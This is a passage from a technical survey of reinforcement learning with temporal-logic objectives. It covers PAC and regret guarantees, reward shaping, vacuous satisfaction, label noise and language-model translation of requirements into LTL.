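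Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme on ten systems, which had up to 2,592 states and products of up to 15,426 states. In the first test, the systems ran without resets. For each method and system, they drew 200 random settings of the learning parameters and trained for 10 million steps with each. The new method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 on every system under at least some settings, while the two older schemes failed under every setting on many systems.

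In the second test, the older schemes could reset the system but the new method still could not, and the researchers tuned all three by hand. The new method was faster than both older schemes on three of the ten systems. On a small frozen-lake grid it took 1 second, against 20 for the sink scheme and 10 for the two-discount scheme. On the system with the most states it took 6.1 seconds, against 3.9 and 2.3. A penalty of −1 was enough on eight systems, but one needed −2 and another −150, so the size of the penalty mattered on at least one system.

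The same paper combines a formula with an ordinary reward, such as energy saved, which the robot should maximise without lowering its satisfaction probability. The best policy may need unlimited memory. For example, if the formula is "infinitely often a" and the robot earns a reward of 1 only on steps when it is away from a, the best policy visits a less and less often but never stops visiting it. The method therefore switches, with probability β per step, to a mode in which rewards are lower until the robot makes an accepting transition. With a small enough β and suitable penalties, the optimal policies satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability and come as close as desired to the best average reward. On seven test systems, all learned policies satisfied their formulas with probability 1, and their average rewards were within 0.1 of the optimum.

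### The open problems of 2021

Alur and colleagues ended their paper with four open problems. One was whether LTL has an optimality-preserving translation to reward machines with limit-average rewards. The construction that stores the observed transitions shows that it does. Another was whether any algorithm learns an optimal policy for every LTL formula in the limit. The sequence of discounted problems shows that one does.

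A third problem was whether a translation that may change the system as well as the reward can succeed without knowing P, provided that a simulator of the old system is enough to simulate the new one. The rewards could be limit-average or discounted. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* does not list this problem among those it resolves, but a positive answer follows for limit-average rewards, because the product of a system with a reward machine is a change of this kind. With discounted rewards, the jump at ε = 0 rules out every translation to a finite system. If there were one, applying it to the quick and the slow route would give a system with finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one of them would be reward-optimal for infinitely many values of ε that approach 0. Discounted values vary continuously with ε, so this policy would also be reward-optimal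 at ε = 0. For positive ε, it must take the slow route with certainty, since no other choice satisfies the formula with probability 1. At ε = 0, the slow route never reaches the target and the quick one reaches it half the time, so the translation fails there.

The fourth problem, on robust translations, remains open. A robust translation turns nearly reward-optimal policies into policies that are nearly optimal for the formula, which matters because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum. Alur and colleagues proved that no robust translation to discounted rewards exists if each step of the new system takes at most one step of the old one, and their proof extends to any fixed limit on the number of steps. They could not rule out a translation with no such limit. They point out that even if one exists, it might be hard to use, because the time the simulator needs for a single step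 might be unbounded.

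## How much data does a guarantee need?

An engineer training a robot has to stop at some point and use the policy learned so far. Convergence in the limit is little help in deciding when. It means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of successive policies approach the best possible value, but it doesn't bound how much training is needed to get close.

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee gives a sufficient number of samples, N. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. For discounted rewards, there are efficient PAC algorithms, for which N grows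 only polynomially.

Regret is a weaker measure. It adds up the shortfalls of all policies used during training:

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^*-v_k\big),$$

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy in episode k. An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K tends to 0. Suppose an algorithm uses a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all others. It is regret-free, since only 1,000 of its first million episodes are bad, but its policies never converge.

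All results in this section are for finite systems and learners with one table entry per state. They do not carry over to neural networks.

### Two docks

Alur and colleagues use two small systems to show why it is harder to learn to satisfy a formula than to maximize a discounted reward. Each system can be pictured as a robot that starts on a left dock and must never fall. It can stay there or cross to a right dock, from which it cannot return. One dock is sound, and the other is so worn that a robot standing on it falls with probability x at each step. The worn dock is the right one in system 1 and the left one in system 2.

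In system 1, the best policy is to stay on the left dock, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. In system 2, the same policy satisfies it with probability 0, because a robot that stays on a worn dock forever will eventually fall. This is true for every positive x, although the transition probabilities of the two systems differ by only x.

An objective is robust if an optimal policy for a slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal in the true system. Safety formulas are not robust, as the docks show, but discounted rewards are. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, a robot earns 100 on the sound dock and 99.99 on a dock with x = 10⁻⁶, so choosing the wrong dock barely reduces its return.

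With x = 10⁻⁶, the learner also gets very little evidence. Even if it takes 10,000 samples from the worn dock, there is about a 99 percent chance that it sees no falls at all, and its data then look the same as if the dock were sound.

### Why no algorithm is PAC for safety

Suppose a PAC algorithm for safety formulas exists. Alur and colleagues derive a contradiction, which works as follows for the docks.

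1. Let ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. This fixes N, since both systems have the same states, actions and formula. Choose x so small that N samples contain no fall with probability at least 0.9. If N is a million, x = 10⁻⁷ is small enough.
2. No policy is within 0.25 of the best in both systems. To be so in system 1, it must stay on the left dock for ever with probability at least 0.75. In system 2 it then falls with probability at least 0.75, so its satisfaction probability is at most 0.25.
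3. Now run the algorithm in a third system, in which both docks are sound. In system 1, it returns a good policy with probability at least 0.9 and sees no fall with probability at least 0.9, so both happen with probability at least 0.8. Without a fall, the data are the same as in the third system. There, too, the algorithm must return a policy that is good for system 1 with probability at least 0.8. The same reasoning applies to system 2. But no policy is good for both, and the two probabilities add up to at least 1.6.

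Alur and colleagues use a slightly different definition of PAC, in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every step and at most N of these outputs may be bad. They therefore look at the first 2N + 1 outputs. Most of these would have to be good for system 1, and most would have to be good for system 2.

For reachability, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derived a lower bound on N. Their robot has two actions in its start state. One leads to the target with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A second system swaps the two actions. Until the robot first leaves the start state, the data are the same in both systems, so for ε below 1/2 the learner is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of them. The probability of N samples without an exit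 is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Half of this must not exceed δ, which gives

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

No single sample size N works for every p. For δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p = 10⁻⁶.

### Only formulas with a deadline

Yang and colleagues' main theorem is that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For example, "A holds now and at the next step" and "reach the goal within 50 steps" are learnable, but reachability, safety and patrolling without a time limit are not.

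The proof that a formula is not learnable uses a run whose outcome is never settled after finitely many steps. A robot that patrols forever satisfies the patrol formula, but after any number of rounds it could still stop for good and violate it. Suppose that at the end of each round the robot chooses between two actions. One leads with probability p to a place where the patrol continues forever, and the other leads with probability p to a place where the robot is stuck. Satisfying the patrol formula is then the same as reaching the first place, so the lower bound applies. Every formula that is not finitary has a run of this kind. For "eventually goal" it is a violating run, because a robot that has waited for any length of time can still reach the goal.

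Conversely, a finitary formula can be turned into a reward given at a fixed final step, and a known PAC algorithm can then learn a near-optimal policy. A deadline also solves the problem with the docks. If the robot must stay on its feet for only 1,000 steps, a worn dock with x = 10⁻⁶ satisfies the formula with probability 0.999, so a learner that cannot tell the docks apart reduces its probability of success by at most 0.001.

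Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme, on the reachability pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the two-discount algorithm eventually returned nearly optimal policies in 90 percent of runs, but it needed many more samples as p fell. The other algorithms showed the same pattern, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell how far along the learning is.

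### Scores that settle early

Changing the objective is another way to get a PAC guarantee. Yang and colleagues (2023) considered any rule that gives each infinite run a score. The score is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a number of steps H such that two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so its score is uniformly continuous exactly when the formula is finitary. A discounted sum is always uniformly continuous. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards scaled so that the largest possible total is 1, the rewards after the first 299 steps contribute less than 0.05 to the total.

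Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The proof cuts each run off after H steps, treats the whole history as the state, and applies a PAC algorithm for finite horizons. If a program can also approximate the objective's value to any precision, a program can compute H, so the learner needs only finitely many computation steps.

A finite number can still be very large. The corridor has 8 cell-action pairs, which give about 10²⁷⁰ histories of 299 steps. In practice nobody would learn with a reward machine this way, because its product with the system is an ordinary discounted problem, for which efficient PAC algorithms exist.

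Yang and colleagues applied the theorem to reward machines, to the two-discount scheme with fixed discount factors, and to a discounted variant of LTL that Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed in 2017. In discounted LTL, each temporal operator expires at a random time, for example with probability 0.01 at every step. "Always on its feet" then means that the robot does not fall before the operator expires. The worn dock with x = 10⁻⁶ scores 0.9999 and the sound dock scores 1, so this objective is robust, unlike the LTL formula.

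They add that the same proof covers the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues, but this seems wrong unless the learner also discounts the steps between accepting visits. Without this discount, two runs can be identical for any number of steps, after which one makes accepting visits forever and scores 1, while the other never makes any and scores 0. This score is not uniformly continuous, and the lower bound for reachability applies to it.

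This kind of PAC guarantee applies only to the new score. If the discount factor is too small, the learner very probably makes the wrong choice, such as taking the quick route in the earlier example.

### What the designer would have to know

The impossibility proof depends on making x too small for the learner to detect, so researchers have recovered PAC guarantees by assuming the designer knows something about the system in advance.

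Several PAC algorithms assume a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If the bound is 0.01 and a robot stands on a dock for 688 steps without falling, the designer can conclude that it cannot fall while standing there, with an error probability of at most 0.001. One of these algorithms, by Voloshin and colleagues in 2022, also needs to sample from any state at will, which Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider impractical in many settings. A designer who wrote the noise into a simulator knows the bound. For a physical robot, assuming a bound means assuming that no rarer events can happen, and rare events are the ones an engineer is least likely to know about. Dividing a continuous space into cells can make the bound very small, since a gust of wind may carry a drone into a distant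 cell with a tiny but positive probability.

The designer may know the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This settles the question of the docks, because only the worn dock has a transition to a fall, but in general it is not enough. In the reachability pair, suppose both actions can lead to both places, and a robot leaving the start state reaches the target nine times in ten with the better action and once in ten with the worse one. The two systems now have the same graph, and the learner gets no evidence about which action is better until the robot first leaves the start state. Engineers often know much of the graph from the geometry, since a robot can't jump over a cell, but the graph would omit any fault they didn't foresee.

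**The mixing time** is roughly the time the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. A designer may be able to estimate it from records if the machine repeats the same cycle all day. But a robot on the worn dock with x = 10⁻⁶ takes a million steps on average to fall, so in a record of 10,000 steps it would appear to have settled long ago.

Suppose the designer knows that, under some optimal policy, successful runs take at most D steps on average to reach the goal. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than D/ε steps. Replacing "eventually goal" with "goal within D/ε steps" therefore makes the specification finitary and lowers the satisfaction probability by at most ε. For D = 200 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 20,000 steps. This may be the easiest assumption to defend in control, because it is about how a good controller behaves, and engineers often have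 a rough idea of how long a task should take.

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still report the smallest ε it can guarantee within a time budget. In the worst case this ε is 1, which makes the guarantee trivial.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Stage k of Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm sets the guess pₖ of the smallest transition probability, the tolerance and the failure probability all to 2⁻ᵏ. Each stage has four steps.

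1. **Simulate.** The robot usually takes the actions that looked best after the previous stage, and now and then a random one. A run ends at the target or when the robot is stuck in a loop. To be sure that a loop has no exit, the algorithm must have tried each action in it at least ln(δ′)/ln(1 − pₖ) times, where δ′ is a small share of the failure probability. If the guess is correct, an exit would almost certainly have shown up by then.
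2. **Estimate the transitions.** From the observed frequency of each transition, the algorithm subtracts a margin of √(ln(2/δ″)/(2n)), where n is the number of tries and δ″ is another small share of the failure probability. The result is very probably no larger than the true probability.
3. **Bound the values.** Once it has merged the loops, the algorithm computes the lower and upper bounds on each state's chance of reaching the target. The estimates for each action add up to less than 1. For the lower bound, the missing probability counts as failure, and for the upper bound it counts as success.
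4. **Output a policy.** In each state, it takes an action with the highest upper bound.

Suppose the robot has tried the quick route 100 times and reached the target 50 times. With δ″ = 0.01, the margin is 0.16, so the bounds are 0.34 and 0.66. After 10,000 tries with the same success rate, they are 0.48 and 0.52.

From some stage on, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. Stage k can still fail with probability up to 2⁻ᵏ, but these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In the example with the slow route and ε = 0.001, any policy within the tolerance is optimal from stage 10 on. The failure probabilities from that stage on add up to at most 2⁻⁹, so with probability above 99.8 percent, every output from stage 10 on is optimal.

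Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, which depends on the number of states and actions and on the denominators of the transition probabilities. For a system with four states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, this bound guarantees optimal outputs only from stage 78 onward. The actual gap is usually far larger than the bound.

The number of simulations is a more serious obstacle. The proof requires more than 10¹⁷ samples of each relevant transition to guarantee the tolerance in stage 2 when ten steps are enough to come close to the best value. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number astronomically large. Their program uses a much smaller number, which grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. Their theorem does not cover this program.

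The tests covered nine standard verification problems with between 7 and 27,766 states, each run ten times. The policies came within 0.01 of the best possible probability after a median of two stages and at most seven. The samples needed ranged from 55 to 569 million. On the largest system, the program found an optimal policy after visiting 3.9 percent of the states. One problem is uninformative because its best probability is 0.00 to two decimals, so any policy would match it.

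On a version of the dining philosophers problem, the policy was already optimal in stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Anyone using the bounds to decide when to stop would have trained much longer than necessary.

### Limiting the losses during training

Majumdar and colleagues assume that the designer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, which lets them bound the regret after any number of episodes. Their basic algorithm handles formulas of the form "avoid the bad states until the goal". In each episode, it works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data so far, picks the most favourable ones, and follows the best policy for them. The robot does well if this optimism is justified, and otherwise collects data that correct it.

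A robot that follows an optimistic policy can get stuck, so each episode has a deadline, in steps, for reaching the goal. The deadline in episode k is set so that, if the optimistic model were true, the robot would miss it with probability at most 1/√k. A robot that enters a bad state goes back to the start and continues the same episode. Episodes that miss their deadline add at most 1 each to the regret, and their number grows only about as fast as √K. Majumdar and colleagues prove the same growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the total regret.

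For general LTL formulas, the algorithm first learns the transition graph. It then forms the product of the system with a deterministic Rabin automaton, finds the regions where a run can settle, and treats the accepting ones as the goal and the others as bad. As the paper states it, the test for accepting regions is too strict, because it rejects any maximal region that contains a bad automaton state. For F G B in a corridor without a stairwell, the robot could stay in room B forever, but the test rejects the whole corridor because the robot could also leave the room. The algorithm would also have to search the smaller regions inside the maximal ones.

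The theoretical bound on the number of steps needed to learn the graph is also large. It contains the factor 1/p^(2|S|), where p is the known lower bound. For 17 states and p = 0.1, this factor is 10³⁴.

The experiments skipped this stage by giving the algorithm the graph. On a grid with 17 states, the average regret fell close to 0 within a few episodes. On a smaller grid, the algorithm converged much faster than an earlier PAC algorithm by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, probably because it updates its policy after every episode, whereas the PAC algorithm waits until it has enough samples. But these grids are easy once the graph is known. A move either succeeds or leaves the robot where it is, so any route to the goal that avoids the walls succeeds with probability 1, and one can find such a route without knowing the transition probabilities.

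The proven bound is much weaker than these results. With 17 states, four actions, δ = 0.1 and a longest deadline of 20 steps, its largest term takes more than 30 billion episodes to fall below 0.1 per episode.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may return bad policies infinitely often, as in the example with episodes 1, 4, 9 and 16. Their own algorithm does not, and it needs no lower bound on the probabilities, but it never reports that the current policy is good. A regret bound, however, provides a stopping rule. Once R(K) is at most 0.01 K, at most one in ten of the first K policies falls short of the best by 0.1 or more, so a policy picked at random from them is within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 0.9.

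## Why does reward design remain an open problem?

The sample bounds in the previous section hold for algorithms that explore a small system systematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores largely at random, and a reward that is faithful to a formula often stays at 0 until the whole task is complete. Before the first success, such a reward gives the learner no basis for choosing one action over another.

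Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, compared two reward designs on a published benchmark in which an agent on a 9 × 9 grid has to visit several colours in order without hitting a wall. With a reward only for episodes that satisfied the formula, Q-learning found a satisfying policy in none of 28 training runs, even with up to 2 million episodes of training. With extra rewards for progress, it found one in all 28, within 3,000 episodes. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, the counts were 0 of 11 without the progress rewards and 11 of 11 with them. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, but these can change which policy is best.

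### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In the errand from room B to room A and back, the robot receives a reward of 1 on completion, the discount factor is 0.9, and the wheels never slip. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every move that brings the robot closer to the room it has to visit next. Completing the errand takes four moves and now gives a discounted return of 2.45. Moving back and forth forever between room B and the hall earns the bonus on every second move and returns 2.63, so the robot does better by never visiting room A.

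Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state z of the product, and adds γΦ(z′) − Φ(z) to the reward for a move from z to z′. Over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(z_{t+1})-\Phi(z_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(z_T)-\Phi(z_0).$$

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The return of every policy then changes by the same amount, −Φ(z₀), so the ranking stays the same. For the errand, let Φ be −0.5 times the number of moves still needed. Shaping then adds 2, which is −Φ(z₀), to the return of both behaviours, and the errand still leads by 0.73.

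| Behaviour | Reward for completion only | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| Shuttling between B and the hall | 0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |

The proof depends on the leftover term γᵀΦ(z_T). If an episode ends after H steps, each run keeps γᴴΦ(z_H), so a potential that measures progress would reward a run for stopping one move short of the goal. Bacchiani avoids this by giving all accepting final states the same potential and all rejecting ones a single lower value. The shaped return is then c + k·p, where p is the satisfaction probability, c is the same for all policies and k is positive. Eventual discounting has the same problem, because a run that stalls close to the goal is discounted no further and keeps its potential forever. With limit-average rewards, the leftover is a bounded number divided by T, so it goes to zero as T grows.

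### Rewards for progress through the automaton

In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) design rewards that encourage a robot to do as much of a task as possible even if it cannot finish. They object that the usual potentials for reward machines give a completed subtask and a collision the same value. Their method covers formulas that a finite run can prove true, such as "collect the orange and the blue flag in either order, without touching the yellow one first". Each automaton state has a distance to acceptance. In this example, the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after one flag and 0 after both. The robot's reward is the reduction in this distance.

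This reward fails on their own example. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that collects the blue flag after 10 moves and then runs out of time scores 0.39. A policy that collects the orange flag after 16 moves and the blue one 4 moves later completes the task but scores 0.34. Adding a small penalty for moves without progress makes things worse, because the best-scoring policy then walks straight into the yellow flag, which ends the episode and the penalties.

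Kwon and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. The algorithm regularly checks the success rate and, if it is too low, adds a large number θ to the distance of the best level the robot has reached and of all levels behind it. With θ = 100, the reward for the second flag is 101 instead of 1. Completing the task now scores 13.85, while stopping after the blue flag still scores 0.39.

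One theorem guarantees that, after enough adjustments, some reward-optimal policy gets as close to acceptance as any policy can. But the theorem counts a level as reached if the policy has any chance of reaching it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one policy finishes the task in 10 moves half the time and otherwise fails, while another always finishes in 20. The final reward is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19 of its face value to the first policy and 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14 to the second. Raising θ scales both values equally, so the reward still favours the policy that fails half the time.

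In experiments on four simulated domains, with ten runs per method, the adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and higher success rates than three reward-machine algorithms with potential-based shaping. The difference was largest when part of the task was impossible, for example because the office was blocked, but the score in those cases counted completed subtasks, which is close to what the method optimises. Two of the baselines did better in an office with noisy movement. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their robot went to the nearest coffee, which left it with a longer route for its other errands.

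### Rewards for progress around a cycle

A patrol has no final state to approach, and a robot may have other objectives while it patrols. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, consider a robot that must satisfy an LTL formula and, subject to that, collect as much of an ordinary reward as possible. They add a weighted reward for the formula to the ordinary reward. If the robot receives the formula's reward only when it visits accepting states, it usually learns to collect the ordinary reward and ignore the formula.

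Their method lists every route through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next. After each run, it rewards the transitions the run completed on the route where it got furthest. Each transition on a route of n transitions gives a reward of 1/n, at most once between visits to accepting states. Suppose the robot must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and has so far visited red and green. The route "red, green, yellow" gives 2/3 and the route "red, then green and yellow together" gives only 1/2, so the method uses the first.

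The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run in three simulated domains. The sparse-reward method uses eventual discounting with extra replayed experience, and the two robustness-reward methods use the margins of the formula.

| Domain | Cycle rewards | Sparse reward | Sparse reward, no ordinary reward | Robustness rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat world | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | not tested |
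| Zones | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buttons | 2.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Two visits in a finite run are weak evidence that a robot will visit "infinitely often", although most of the alternatives made no visits. Following the formula also reduced ordinary reward in the flat world, where the robot with cycle rewards collected 45 units and the robot that ignored the formula collected 103.

The intermediate rewards between two accepting visits add up to at most 1, so a run that stalls gains no more than the value of one extra accepting visit. Shah and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still approximately optimal for the formula if there is a gap between the value of the best policies and that of all others. A smaller gap requires a larger weight. In continuous systems the gap is unknown and may be 0, so they tuned the weight by hand. In the flat world, weights of 100 and 200 led to no accepting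 visits, and weights of 300 and 400 led to about two.

### Formulas that are partly true

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lets each label take any value between 0 and 1. For a cart balancing a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. As with the robustness value, "and" takes a minimum and "eventually" a maximum. The monitor stores the running minima and maxima in registers and gives the formula's current degree of truth as the reward at every step, so the learner gets feedback long before the run ends.

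Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor computes a formula's degree of truth correctly, but the policy with the largest total reward may still not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For example, if the formula is "eventually goal" over 100 steps, a robot that moves at once to a place where the label is 0.9 and stays there earns 90. A robot that reaches the goal after 50 steps, by a detour on which the label stays at 0, earns only 50. The product they define also omits the registers from its state, so the same move can earn different rewards in different runs.

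Adalat and Belardinelli compared the graded monitor with a yes-or-no monitor and with the hand-written reward in 12 standard environments, measuring task completion averaged over all of training. The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of them. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, the graded monitor scored 94.8 percent and the yes-or-no monitor 4.8 percent. The graded monitor lost only in the grid world Frozen Lake, by 59.0 percent to 62.2 percent. The hand-written reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments, often by a wide margin. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in grid worlds, a simple distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can attract the agent to the wrong places.

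### Changing the data instead of the reward

Another option is to keep the sparse reward and give the learner more useful experience. In *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), the learner replays each recorded step once for every automaton state, as with reward machines. The method then adds hindsight experience replay, which treats the point where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. This gives the learner examples of success even if it has never reached the real goal.

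They tested plain learning, each kind of replay alone, and the combination on parking tasks in which a simulated car had to reach points in order. Over 20 runs per method, the combination was the best or close to the best on all four tasks, and on the hardest it was the only method that learned a successful policy. The real goal still earns the reward the formula prescribes, but no theorem guarantees that learning finds the best policy. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hindsight replay may bias the value estimates. For example, if a car skids into a parking space by accident, the relabelled run counts as a success for that space, even though the same manoeuvre may often end elsewhere.

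Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, change only how the robot explores. Some exploratory moves are random, and others are those most likely to bring the automaton closer to acceptance. As the exploration fades out, the best policy for the reward stays the same. They explicitly leave open whether that policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, since their method works with any reward.

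### A formula too coarse to learn from

Sometimes the formula itself gives the learner too little to work with. A goal region may include a corner from which the robot cannot continue, or two goals may be so far apart that the robot rarely gets from one to the other. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, repair such formulas automatically. Their program, AutoSpec, represents the task as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks of the form "get from this region to that one while staying safe". When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec tries four repairs in turn:

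- It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe region.
- It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
- It shrinks the starting region to the states from which runs succeeded.
- It looks for a route through another region of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that, for all four repairs, every run that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original. However, some runs that satisfy the original may not satisfy the repaired formula. If the learner's first successful runs all used one side of the goal region, the repair may exclude the other side, which a better policy might have used. The best policy for the new formula can therefore be worse than the best for the old one. They also explain that no repair method can guarantee both soundness and success in every case, because for general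 continuous systems it is undecidable whether a policy meets even a simple reachability requirement.

In tests on grids of rooms, each designed to contain one fault, the repairs raised the success rate as follows.

| Fault | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Goal region contains a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest path runs through a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Long route without waypoints | 20% | 90% |
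| Some starting states are hopeless | 40% | 80% |

On randomly generated grids with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 percent and increased training time from 240 to 390 seconds. With a different learning algorithm, which spread its effort over all edges at once, several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec had nothing to learn from and could not repair the formula. The method of Ambadkar and colleagues thus eases the problem of sparse rewards but still needs a few successes to start with.

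### Satisfied for trivial reasons

A policy can also satisfy a formula without doing what the designer intended. Bacchiani's main example is a grid on which the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and obey the clause "whenever *act* occurs, *reset* must follow". One route to the goal passes through the *act* square and then the *reset* square. Another, equally short, avoids *act*, so the clause is vacuously true. Both routes satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same task reward. To detect this, one replaces *reset* with "false" and checks whether the run still satisfies the formula. If it does, the clause was vacuously true on that run.

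Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared how often the clause was vacuous on successful runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, policies trained with the sparse reward had vacuity 0.24 higher than comparable policies, and those trained with the potential-based reward had vacuity 0.17 lower. By the cancellation argument above, these two rewards have the same optimal policies, but shaping can still affect which of those policies the learner finds.

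A policy can legitimately satisfy the clause by avoiding *act*. But if something other than the agent's choice triggers *act* after deployment, the policy's response will be untested. In a taxi environment, all the learned policies avoided the maintenance warning, so the requirement to return for maintenance never applied.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, that policy is also optimal for the weakened formula, so any difference between the two trained policies may be due to chance. Only 631 of the 4,526 subformula occurrences in 173 published specifications passed basic checks for whether such a test makes sense.

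### Labels that misread the state

So far the labels have been correct, but a robot with a camera has to infer from an image whether it is in room A. Suppose its classifier wrongly reports A in 5 percent of images from the hall, independently for each image. After 20 such images, the chance of at least one false report is 64 percent. A single false report moves the reward machine from "A is due" to "B is due", and the robot can then collect its reward without visiting room A. The robot may even learn to wait in the hall for a false report.

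*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward machine from a task description and a vision-language model to label the images. It keeps a probability for each machine state to limit the effect of wrong labels. Suppose room A appears in 10 percent of images, and the classifier detects it in 90 percent of those images but also reports it in 5 percent of the others. A report of A is then correct with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045) = 2/3, so two thirds of the probability moves to the state "B is due". The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward. The language model also supplies physical preconditions, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be open.

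On grid navigation, robotic manipulation and object collection in a 3D world, the method succeeded more often than other methods that derive rewards from vision-language models. It still needs some correct labels, because Parac and colleagues estimate the error rates by comparing the model's labels with the true ones. They also assume that errors in successive images are independent. A classifier that mistakes a particular poster for the entrance to room A will probably make the same mistake in the next image, so the repeated errors would make the machine far too confident.

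Olivieri and colleagues object to labelling functions in general, calling them error-prone black boxes. In their logic, the formula contains the condition itself, such as (x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r², and a standard solver evaluates it on the state. The designer does not have to write code for each label, and the threshold r is visible in the formula. This works when the state contains coordinates, but not when it is an image.

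### Formulas that say the wrong thing

People misread LTL too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of such misconceptions, tested learners and researchers in four rounds over two years and found several recurring ones. Experts are not immune. In their introduction to LTL, Shah and colleagues express "reach the yellow, then the red region" as F y ∧ X F r. A robot that visits red at step 3 and yellow at step 10 satisfies this formula, because nothing in it requires red to come after yellow. The correct version is F(y ∧ X F r). (The formula plays no part in their experiments.)

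Several groups have measured how well language models translate requirements into formal specifications. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without any examples and got 49 right. One typical error was to read "unless" as a plain negation, when it meant that a condition holds until something else happens.

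Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models from 2025 translate 15 software requirements five times each, producing 450 formulas. Depending on the model, between 63 and 83 percent of its formulas were correct at the first attempt. Newer models have since replaced most of the six and probably do better. The requirements differ from those in the aerospace study, so comparing the two studies does not show how much models have improved.

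Success rates differed greatly between requirements. Two had success rates of 100 percent, while one that allowed a manual override except under two special conditions had 17 percent. A typical wrong answer was "always, if the mode is selected and neither condition holds, then the override is permitted at the next step". When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the override is permitted. The formula therefore never forbids the override, although the requirement was meant to forbid it under those conditions. In all, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated, and 32 that left out part of the requirement.

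Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is not reliable either. GPT 5.2 had the highest first-attempt accuracy but was the least consistent model, partly because it wrote the same correct meaning in different ways. Some requirements also have no right answer. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tested small language models, reports a benchmark sentence whose meaning remained unclear even with the official formula at hand: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

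### Has logic solved the design problem or moved it?

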